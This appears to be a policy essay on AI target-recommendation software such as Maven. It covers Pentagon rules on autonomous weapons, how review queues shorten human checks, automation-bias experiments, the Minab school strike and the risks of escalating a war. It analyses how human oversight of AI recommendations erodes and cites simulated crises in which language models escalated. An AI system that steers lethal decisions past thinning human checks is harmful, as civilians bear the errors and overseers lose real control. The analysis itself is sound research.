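The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", but the boundary is not that clear. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system may find and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator and prioritise selected targets. Maven does much the same work. The directive covers these functions when they are part of a weapon system, but apparently not when they run on a separate platform in an operations centre. It relies on the department's dictionary to define "weapon system".

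There is a reasonable case for leaving decision support out. A person selects each target and is already subject to the law of war and the rules of engagement. Maven also handles a lot of data that never leads to a strike, and treating all of it as part of a weapon would overwhelm the reviewers.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue the opposite. They say people read the directive as covering only the drone or munition that delivers the force, although its definition depends on what the human does. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike could meet the same definition, and they expect such software to soon work without an operator. They want the definition to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands one.

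Bondar and Mande's proposal may not cover the chain of strikes in the quarry. The watch officer agreed to every strike, so the software never engaged anything without human intervention. They also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That wording would probably include Maven, but it is broader than their own definition. Much of their paper urges the American military to field such software faster. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a more modest update and traces the problem to a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

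Wider coverage would leave another gap, because the rule on time and area applies to each engagement separately. Each strike in the hypothetical chain was over in minutes and stayed within the area the watch officer intended, so every strike could comply even if the series went far beyond what the colonel had approved. To close this gap, the rule would have to require checking each new engagement against the approval that began the series.

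#### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The deadline for the update has passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

The memorandum covers more than weapons. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. It also orders a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems. Either the requirement or the policy could apply to decision support, but the memorandum does not specify when a commander's approval of a strike expires.

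Until new rules appear, the Pentagon's general guidelines on responsible AI fill some of the gap, but weakly. They come from a 2021 memo whose six tenets encourage monitoring of systems in use. Alissa Czyz directed a review of the guidelines for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she points out that the memo is "not a department instruction".

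Her office surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and for tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, since there are more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But a drift from the approved target to its neighbours would appear only once the system was in use, so an unmonitored system could keep proposing such targets for a long time.

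### Delegated authority to strike again

Many officers would object that commanders routinely delegate the authority to strike again, and must. Artillery crews expect their first shells to miss. An observer watches where they land and sends corrections, without a commander approving each one. A radar that survives a strike may guide a missile at the next aircraft within minutes. If radio links fail, a commander who insists on approving every shot may be out of reach when a decision is needed. American doctrine lets a commander authorise another attempt without a full damage assessment after a confirmed miss.

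The objection succeeds against any rule that the commander must approve each shot. But a commander who delegates also sets the scope of the delegation in advance. The colonel could have told the watch officer to hit the launcher again with the same missiles until 14:30, as long as it was in the quarry or on the track, it could still fire, and nobody new had arrived. That instruction takes a few seconds to give and covers all five parts. The colonel could also have included the truck, if it stayed on the track and the drone had seen soldiers loading missiles onto it. The colonel could not have included the house, because at 14:00 nobody knew that it mattered.

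Directive 3000.09 shows where the Pentagon is most willing to grant broad authority in advance. Autonomous weapons normally need senior review before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they select only objects as targets. In those cases a delay could kill the people under attack, and the target is typically an incoming missile. Striking a truck that is driving away is much less urgent, and the house, unlike a missile, had people in it.

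A narrow approval can let a target escape. If the watch officer needs five minutes to reach the colonel and the truck needs three to reach the village, asking first means losing the chance to strike the truck. A commander can accept that loss, write a wider approval beforehand, or give the officer authority to make new decisions. An officer with that authority can't rely on the colonel's earlier checks and has to verify the truck and weigh the harm, however little time there is.

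Delegation may soon extend to software. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says the doctrine describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas it describes current practice as a human initiating them. The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

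If the military adopts what the doctrine describes, the advance approval could be the last decision a person actively makes. Its limits would then have to be in a form that software can apply. A deadline of 14:30 and a boundary around a quarry are easy to program, but the condition that no new people who might be civilians have arrived is much harder, and it is the most likely to change after an explosion.

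## Checking recommendations under time pressure

An officer needs time to make a new decision about a truck or a house. The officer has less time if the target may leave or if many other recommendations are already waiting for the same officer. Software that proposes targets faster lengthens this queue unless someone adds reviewers or the reviewers spend less time on each proposal.

### Why checks get shorter

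Suppose one reviewer needs an average of five minutes to check a recommendation, and so can handle 12 an hour. If an average of 10 arrive each hour, the reviewer has ten minutes an hour to spare. A line still forms because recommendations come in clusters, some take much longer to check than others, and the reviewer can't use a quiet spell to check targets the software hasn't proposed yet.

In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, arrivals and review times both vary at random. The average wait is then:

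> Average hours from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − arrivals per hour)

At 10 arrivals an hour, the wait is 1 ÷ (12 − 10) hours, or half an hour, including the five minutes of checking. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, it is two hours, so a 15% increase in workload quadruples the wait.

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Recommendations in the line | Decisions that take over 30 minutes |
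|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 5 | 37% |
| 11 | 1 hour | 11 | 61% |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 23 | 78% |
| 11.9 | 10 hours | 119 | 95% |

The last column matters if the target is a launcher that will drive off within half an hour. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, nearly four in five decisions about such targets come too late.

The easiest way to shorten the queue is to check each recommendation less thoroughly. When 11.5 recommendations arrive an hour, cutting each check by 33 seconds, to about four and a half minutes, brings the average wait back down to 30 minutes. Cutting each check to four minutes reduces the wait to 17 minutes. Reviewers may do this without being ordered to and without being careless. When hurried, they will probably skip a step that rarely finds a problem, such as comparing the latest satellite picture with an older one.

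Strikes that prompt further recommendations add to the reviewer's load. Suppose 10 new recommendations still arrive each hour, but one in ten of all those reviewed leads to a strike that produces another recommendation for the same desk. Total arrivals rise to about 11.1 an hour, and the average wait rises from 30 minutes to 68. If one in six leads to such a strike, arrivals reach 12 an hour and the line grows without limit. The recommendations that follow strikes also tend to be more urgent, so a reviewer who takes them first makes everything else wait longer.

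Adding a second reviewer would reduce the time pressure far more than shortening the checks. Two people sharing 11.5 arrivals an hour would bring the average time down to six and a half minutes, with checks still averaging five minutes. Commanders can also discard low-priority proposals or accept that some targets will escape. The exact times depend on the model's assumptions. If every check took exactly five minutes, the average time with one reviewer would be 17.5 minutes at 10 arrivals an hour and about an hour at 11.5. It would still rise steeply as the reviewer ran out of spare time.

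A shorter check can be as good as a longer one. If software puts the old and new pictures side by side, a reviewer may do in three minutes what used to take five. To tell whether faster checks are worse, investigators would need to know which steps, if any, reviewers have stopped doing.

### A thousand targets in a day

The first day's total in Iran was more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent about 29 minutes on each.

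Most of the review work came earlier, so neither figure is the real review time. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, from interviews with former military officials, that Central Command keeps a target list the United States has compiled over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 20 people had each worked two eight-hour shifts and split all 1,000 targets between them, they would have had about 19 minutes per target. But no one has published how many people took part, and each target passes through several specialists.

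The average also doesn't show when the work was done. Analysts may have spent weeks on a target in 2013 and one minute in 2026, and only in that minute could they find out what had changed since 2013. A second strike, however, is nearly always dynamic, so there may be no old file to rely on, and the time for review starts when the target appears.

In the best-known report of an actual review time, an Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, it attributes how Israel used the system to the level of confidence its commanders accepted. If this is right, slower reviewers working to the same standard might have approved many of the same names.

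### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead someone to follow bad advice, which researchers call an error of commission. It can also lead someone to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, which they call an error of omission. In targeting, an officer may approve a wrong target because the software ranks it first, or fail to check the date of a photograph because the software gave no warning about it.

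The engineer Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, applied the idea to urgent military decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once they have accepted a computer's solution as correct, and that time pressure can make this worse. Her paper predates current AI systems by many years and is best read as an early statement of the hypothesis.

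Making the software more accurate may not solve this problem. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this type with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who checks 80 recommendations a day from a system that is wrong once in 500 will go about six days between errors. After a week of finding nothing, the reviewer will find it harder to justify spending the full five minutes on each check.

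#### Nine thousand adults and an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested the hypothesis on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate their own understanding.

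#### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point took part in the same experiment. The course director had invited 529. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave feedback. They then completed ten scored rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with some of the aircraft's features partly or wholly hidden. After their first answer, they received a recommendation from a source that the experimenters described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In some rounds, participants received no recommendation and could not revise their answer.

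| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, where the AI advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in twelve, and members of the public nearly one time in five. These estimates adjust for age, sex, accuracy in practice, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

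The adjustment for accuracy matters because the public did barely better than chance in practice. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to defer to anyone who claims to know, so a high rate of switching may partly reflect how hard they found the task. The difference between the groups remains after the adjustment, but the two surveys took place three years apart. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the result, but say they can't prove it.

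The last row of the table probably overstates distrust of AI. The number of rounds analysed is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the analysis includes rounds where people's first answer already matched correct advice, so they had no reason to switch. For the same reason, the rate of automation bias would be higher if it were calculated only for people who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice.

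Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the advice came from a source described as thoroughly tested, and 4.6% of the time when the source was described as still in testing. Whether the source was human or AI made little difference. In the experiment, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. The researchers interpreted the cadets' greater trust in tested sources as well calibrated, and in real life it often would be. Officers may likewise trust a system because it has passed its tests, even where conditions have changed. In 2021, according to Military Times, an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence rating was 90%.

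#### What remains untested

Neither experiment tested a second recommendation after a participant had accepted the first. Each of the ten rounds showed a separate aircraft with at most one recommendation, and a participant's decisions in one round didn't change the next. Cummings's paper doesn't cover this case either.

People who approved the first strike might be more willing to approve the next, because doubting the second target would mean doubting their earlier decision. Seeing a burning van might instead make them more careful. An experiment could show two groups the same doubtful second target and tell only one group that they had already approved an attack on the vehicle the target's occupants came from. If approval rates differed, the earlier decision would be the likely cause.

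Comparing the cadets with the public doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure either, because both groups worked under it in every scored round. The experiment could measure only errors of commission, because advice always followed a first answer. The researchers note that they couldn't test whether people overlook a problem when the machine gives no advice.

Real accidents are no easier to classify. Crootof, as noted earlier, treats the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes as a case of trusting a misleading icon. Kahn and colleagues cite the same accident as an example of the opposite failure. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew rejected its output. The crew may have believed one part of the display and disregarded another. If so, training them to trust the system less, or to trust it more, would not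 have addressed the problem.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described small failures that added up and several missed chances to prevent the strike.

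Straight Arrow News gives two death tolls. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reports at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so the story still depends largely on leaks.

#### The outdated record

Satellite images from 2013 show the school's site and a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy as a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

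The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 noted them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

That database, the Modernized Integrated Database or MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its intended replacement, an automated system called MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office warned of long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

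The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the painted walls and the pitch were already there, and a careful look at even the old image might have raised doubts if it was sharp enough. Albergotti's sources say reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared recent images with older ones. Reviewers are more likely to skip that comparison when they have a long queue.

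#### Warnings and expediency

In July CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems contained warnings that some of the Iranian records were outdated and needed review. According to Straight Arrow News's account of the report, three sources said senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" while the military rushed to build its target lists, and that this directly contributed to the attack on the school. Officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

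A mobile launcher may leave before anyone has finished checking it, but a building will still be there the next day, so the hurry to strike buildings came from the plan. According to officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, and planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Delaying a strike on a target with a doubtful record until the second day would have lost some of that surprise. For a naval headquarters, that might have been a serious loss, but someone would have had to weigh it against the chance that the record was wrong.

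American doctrine also has an optional procedure, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the attack, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting procedure.

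#### What staff expected of Maven

Maven received the site with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and recommended it as a target for the first day. People involved in the internal review said staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and compare them with the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. That time refers to preparing the lists, not checking each building, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent examining the school.

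Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. If the staff assumed that a record without a flag was sound, they made an error of omission, a type of error the West Point experiment could not measure.

This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which warnings did exist. The warnings may have been in the databases but not on the screens that staff used, or commanders may have seen warnings that junior staff did not. Published accounts don't settle this. Better training in how AI fails might help when people rely on a check that nobody has made, but it would do little about a commander who knows of a doubt and has decided there is no time to resolve it.

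Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

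Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work says these functions have caught some anomalies. If so, software can do some of the checking that staff had expected it to do. It is unknown whether the new functions would have caught this record, particularly since the 2019 note was in a system that was not connected to the database.

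#### The civilian-harm team

After its mistaken strike in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent such errors by mapping the civilians around a target and proposing ways to attack it that are less dangerous to them. About 200 people once did this work, according to ProPublica reporting that Straight Arrow News cites. Hegseth cut their number by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from 10 people to one. The command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

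No member of that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Its review was not mandatory but had become routine. If each review took an hour, cutting a team from ten people to one would increase the time needed to review 1,000 targets from two and a half working weeks to about half a year.

The officials said it was unclear whether the review would have raised questions. But the team's task was to ask who lived and worked near a target, and the school operated openly and had a website. A civilian-harm specialist seems more likely to have searched for it than a planner trying to finish a list.

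### People, software and fault

In March many people suspected that AI had picked the school. Albergotti's sources rejected this and blamed the analysts who compile target lists, saying they had missed or failed to record publicly known information. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the error. Image software can compare satellite pictures pixel by pixel, and former officials told him that reviewers would have requested such a comparison if they had noticed an anomaly. An internet search could also have prevented the strike.

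Others reached similar conclusions. RUSI called the strike a human error caused by faulty historical data and probably made worse by the loss of civilian-harm staff. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the strike almost certainly hit coordinates that someone had supplied, though he had no inside knowledge. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism.

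These arguments are persuasive about where the false information came from. Nothing published suggests that Maven invented the target or misread a picture of it. But Albergotti, writing in March, concluded too early that the suspicion of AI had proved wrong. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon's own investigators found that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

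The two findings are compatible. Analysts can be to blame for a wrong record, and the software can still make it less likely that anyone catches the error, by moving the record quickly into a list that looks finished. Military Times reports that the language model in Maven also drafts legal justifications for strikes. If so, a lawyer with little time may start from a complete argument for the strike, based on the same false record.

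Showing how much the software mattered would require a comparison with earlier practice. In the mid-2010s, before Maven, some American target data in Syria was already 10 or 20 years old. Staff working by hand from the Minab record could have made the same mistake. But they probably could not have prepared so many targets in the time. Fewer old records would then have reached the strike list at once, and an attack on that scale might have been impossible. This connects the software to the risk without claiming that AI chose the school.

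The explanation also doesn't shift responsibility away from commanders. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at Central Command, said at a CSIS event that a commander would ultimately answer for a lethal strike, "not a machine or a software engineer".

### The investigations

When Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation on 7 March, neither the United States nor Israel had acknowledged the strike. By then, a preliminary American review had found that the United States was probably responsible. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff had known within hours. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and as late as 14 July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

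On 17 September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck a school in Minab. The mission called the school "clearly identifiable", according to Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown*. It reached the same legal conclusion about an attack on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd that killed 22 civilians.

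The mission said that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the Minab target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It concluded that they had acted recklessly, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Recklessness broadly means knowingly taking a serious risk, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. An old record that nobody questioned would look more like negligence, but CNN's account of commanders disregarding warnings, if true, would support the finding of recklessness.

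"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the mission cannot convict anyone. The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report. A senior administration official had told the Los Angeles Times that the United States does not target civilians. That responds to an accusation of deliberately attacking children, but a finding of recklessness doesn't require intent to attack them.

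The Pentagon's full investigation began in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress to publish the findings. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October to ask about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at the school. By mid-October, according to The Straits Times, his advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

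Both chambers of Congress have draft provisions to force the report's release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, so the Pentagon would face no deadline while the investigation stays formally unfinished. No official findings appear to have come out since.

### Whether Minab was a chain

Two missiles hit the site, and witnesses remember two explosions. The second missile counts here as a second strike in a chain only if someone recommended or ordered it partly because of what the first had done. If a commander ordered both missiles for one target at the same time, they belong to a single engagement.

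Witnesses differ on how much time passed. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) includes an interview with Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescue workers. A preschool teacher told them that the first blast shattered the windows. She was telling the children to get under their desks when another strike followed "in quick succession".

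Other accounts imply a longer gap. 24ur, a Slovenian news site, cites Middle East Eye interviews with two rescuers and the father of a girl who died. One rescuer said that after the first missile, a teacher and the head moved a group of pupils into the prayer room for safety, and the head phoned parents to collect them. The second missile then hit the area of the prayer room, and few of those inside survived. The father said the school called him after the first attack and that his daughter was killed in the second, before he could reach her.

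Both accounts could be honest, since people who have lived through an explosion often misjudge time, and the preschool teacher and the rescuers were in different places. But moving a class and making a few calls would take at least a few minutes, which is hard to reconcile with children still getting under their desks.

Esmaeil Baqaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, drew a stronger conclusion, calling the attack a "double-tap", according to Middle East Eye. No published evidence shows that the attackers waited for people to gather, and a gap between two explosions is not enough to establish it.

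The missile's speed gives some reason to doubt that the second strike was a separate decision. A Tomahawk flies at about 880 kilometres an hour, or nearly 15 kilometres a minute. If someone launched the second missile only after seeing the first explosion, and it arrived ten minutes after the first, the ship would have had to be within about 150 kilometres, even with no time for assessment, approval and preparation. Unless the interval was much longer than the witnesses suggest, the second missile was probably already in the air when the first hit. Operators can redirect some versions in flight, so a late decision is possible, but nobody has reported one here.

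If both missiles were part of one order, Minab resembles the loss of Flight 752 more than the attack at Barisha. Two missiles were fired on the basis of one identification, and nobody is known to have reconsidered it between them. To save the children who reached the prayer room, someone would then have had to recognise the mistake after the first explosion and be able to stop or divert the second missile. The strike order and the two launch times would show whether anyone made a second decision, and both are presumably in the report the Pentagon is holding.

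## How a series of strikes can escalate a conflict

A second strike escalates a conflict only if at least one side regards it as a significant change. That side may be an adversary who knows nothing about how the attacker chose the target. A second strike can also kill the wrong people, or go beyond what a commander approved, without changing the course of the war.

Soldiers also use "escalation" to describe troops stepping up the force they use within one encounter, which the American military calls "escalation of force". At Barisha, troops fired warning shots across a road, then hit a van, then fired on the men who ran from it. The war against Islamic State didn't grow as a result. But one small missile can escalate a war if it kills a president or lands in a neutral country.

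### Kinds of escalation

In 2004, escalation ran out of control in a US Air Force war game, surprising both the players and the people running it. The Air Force then commissioned *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) from RAND, an American research institute. The study defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds are subjective, so the two sides may place them differently, and a government may not know where its own threshold lies until someone crosses it.

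The RAND researchers distinguish three ways a conflict can escalate. The last column applies each to the invented strike on a launcher in a quarry.

| Kind | What happens | Historical case | In the quarry example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A side knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain | Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War | The president orders strikes on the enemy capital to force a surrender |
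| Inadvertent | A side acts on purpose but doesn't expect the enemy to see the act as crossing a line | The advance of UN forces into North Korea in 1950, after which China entered the war | The colonel approves a strike on a nearby radar, unaware that it also warns of nuclear attack |
| Accidental | Something happens that the leaders never intended | German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940 | The bomb falls on the wrong house |

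An accidental strike can lead to deliberate escalation. After German bombers hit London by mistake in 1940, British bombers raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities, which it did for months.

Accidental escalation can also occur when forces deliberately do something their leaders did not intend. In the quarry example, the watch officer meant to destroy the house, but the colonel had approved only a strike on the launcher. If bombing the house had enlarged the war, that would have been accidental escalation under RAND's definition, even though every weapon and computer worked as designed.

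Escalation is vertical when the fighting becomes more intense, through new weapons, new kinds of target or more attacks. A rise from 50 to 500 targets a day could therefore be vertical escalation even if the attacker has struck the same kinds of target before. Escalation is horizontal when the fighting spreads to new places. Bombing closer and closer to a capital may be both vertical and horizontal escalation.

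In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, where leaders had to decide at each rung whether to go on. He thought an accident was unlikely to lead to nuclear annihilation, but feared that nations might choose to climb. The RAND researchers object that nobody can fall up a ladder, and prefer the image of people crossing a steep mountainside, who may slip. They also describe how the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping escalated during the Second World War, though no single attack changed the terms of the war. The campaign did little damage early on but had wrecked Japan's economy by the end.

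The political scientist Barry Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, showed how ordinary military operations might turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. In a war in Europe, NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars to protect its aircraft, and hunted Soviet submarines in the Arctic. Each attack would have made military sense, but together they might have convinced Soviet leaders that they were losing both their warning of a nuclear attack and their means of answering one, and tempted them to use nuclear weapons while they still could. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, developed this into a general account of how conventional war can escalate without an accident or any wish for nuclear war. His European case is the closest precedent for a dangerous series of AI-recommended strikes, though people would have chosen all the targets.

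### What the adversary can see

Suppose the watch officer at the quarry also approves the strike on the three vehicles that arrive at the rubble. Within about half an hour, the attacker has destroyed a launcher and a house, shot at a truck, and killed the people who came to help. The enemy's commanders cannot see the ranked list that led the attacker from one target to the next. They may conclude that the attacker knew about the house all along, used the launcher as bait and waited for the rescuers.

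Serb leaders misread NATO's intentions in this way during its 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serbs. NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles for the first time in the conflict, against an air-defence site, because the missiles suited the job. The RAND researchers recount that Serb leaders took this as a major escalation. When NATO's attacks on air defences spread from eastern to western Bosnia, Serb leaders also thought NATO was deliberately widening the war, but the attacks had spread because enough aircraft had become available.

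The Bosnian case also weakens the argument against AI in particular. People chose those missiles, and the Serbs could observe NATO's planning no better than an adversary today can observe Maven's workings. Software would increase the risk of escalation only if it produced misleading sequences of strikes more often than human planners do, or more convincing ones, and nobody has measured either. The adversary is also right to hold the attacking state responsible, since an officer approved every strike.

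Many of the best-known escalations also involved no misunderstanding. Germany knew that unrestricted submarine warfare might bring the United States into the First World War and went ahead because it hoped to starve Britain first. On this view, the orders and aims that leaders set matter more than how targets get on a list. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives a hint of this in a few simulated crises between language models, which escalated only once one side had an explicit objective.

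### Repetition as evidence of intent

An adversary may forgive one strike as a mistake but conclude from a second that the attacks are deliberate. This inference can be reasonable. Suppose the enemy's leaders think there is a 20% chance that an attack on one of their ministries was deliberate. If it was, they expect a second strike 90% of the time. If it was a mistake, they expect one only 10% of the time, because the attacker would notice the error and stop. By Bayes' rule, a second strike raises the probability that the attack was deliberate to 69%.

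If the leaders know that the attacker's software tends to propose follow-on strikes, and expect a second strike after half of all mistakes, the chance that the strikes were intentional rises only to 31%. Repetition is weaker evidence of intent when a system produces it routinely. Knowing this could calm an adversary who understands the system, but one who doesn't, or who assumes that its enemy is lying about it, will still reach roughly the higher figure.

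Some serious mistaken strikes have not led to escalation. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. American officials said that they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and that their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The Chinese government rejected the explanation and suspended military contacts, but didn't respond with force. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Iranian leaders called the attack deliberate, and about two weeks later they accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think they did so partly because they believed that the United States was about to enter the war in earnest. If so, interpreting a mistake as a deliberate attack made them more willing to stop fighting.

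An adversary may also miss the message when an attacker intends repeated strikes to send one. From 1965, the United States gradually stepped up its bombing of North Vietnam, flying more sorties, hitting more important targets and striking closer to Hanoi. American planners meant the increases as a warning of worse to come. The RAND researchers judge that the message came across less clearly than Washington intended, and that North Vietnam would probably have kept fighting even if it had understood.

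These cases weaken the premise but do not refute it. An opponent may see a series of strikes as a decision to widen the war, but may also see it as less serious than the attacker intended, and leaders who do see a threat may back down. Most of the mistakes that governments tolerated without escalating were single events, which gave officials days or weeks to apologise and explain. An apology for the embassy bombing in Belgrade would have been much harder to believe if a second embassy had been hit the next morning.

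### Lines the approver does not know about

Chinese missile command centres pose a similar risk today to Posen's radars. Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* quotes the Pentagon's 2019 report on Chinese military power, which acknowledged that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could also damage China's control of its nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then feel they had to use those weapons or lose them. An officer who approved a strike on such a centre might see it as just another conventional target.

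Software could steer officers towards command centres that serve nuclear forces as well as other units. A centre that serves many units will tend to score highly on military value, and one that also serves nuclear forces is likely to be larger, better connected and busier. Earlier strikes can also raise its score, because if they destroy the smaller centres, surviving units may send more messages through the main one, which would make it look more important. This is an inference about how a ranking would behave, not a description of any known system.

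A country's red line can be hard to identify, even for historians with access to the archives. In 1950 American leaders considered whether China would enter the Korean War and dismissed the possibility. Scholars long believed that China entered because UN forces were approaching the Yalu River, on its border. Later work on Chinese records, which RAND cites, suggests that the red line was the 38th parallel, which UN forces had crossed much earlier. China had tried to warn the United States, but too subtly. No database the Americans could have compiled that autumn would have identified the correct line.

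Software might still apply a known red line more reliably than a tired officer would. If a no-strike list covers the shared command centres, it applies to the thousandth recommendation as strictly as to the first. But the list does not prevent strikes from crossing a red line that nobody has entered, or one that changes during the war.

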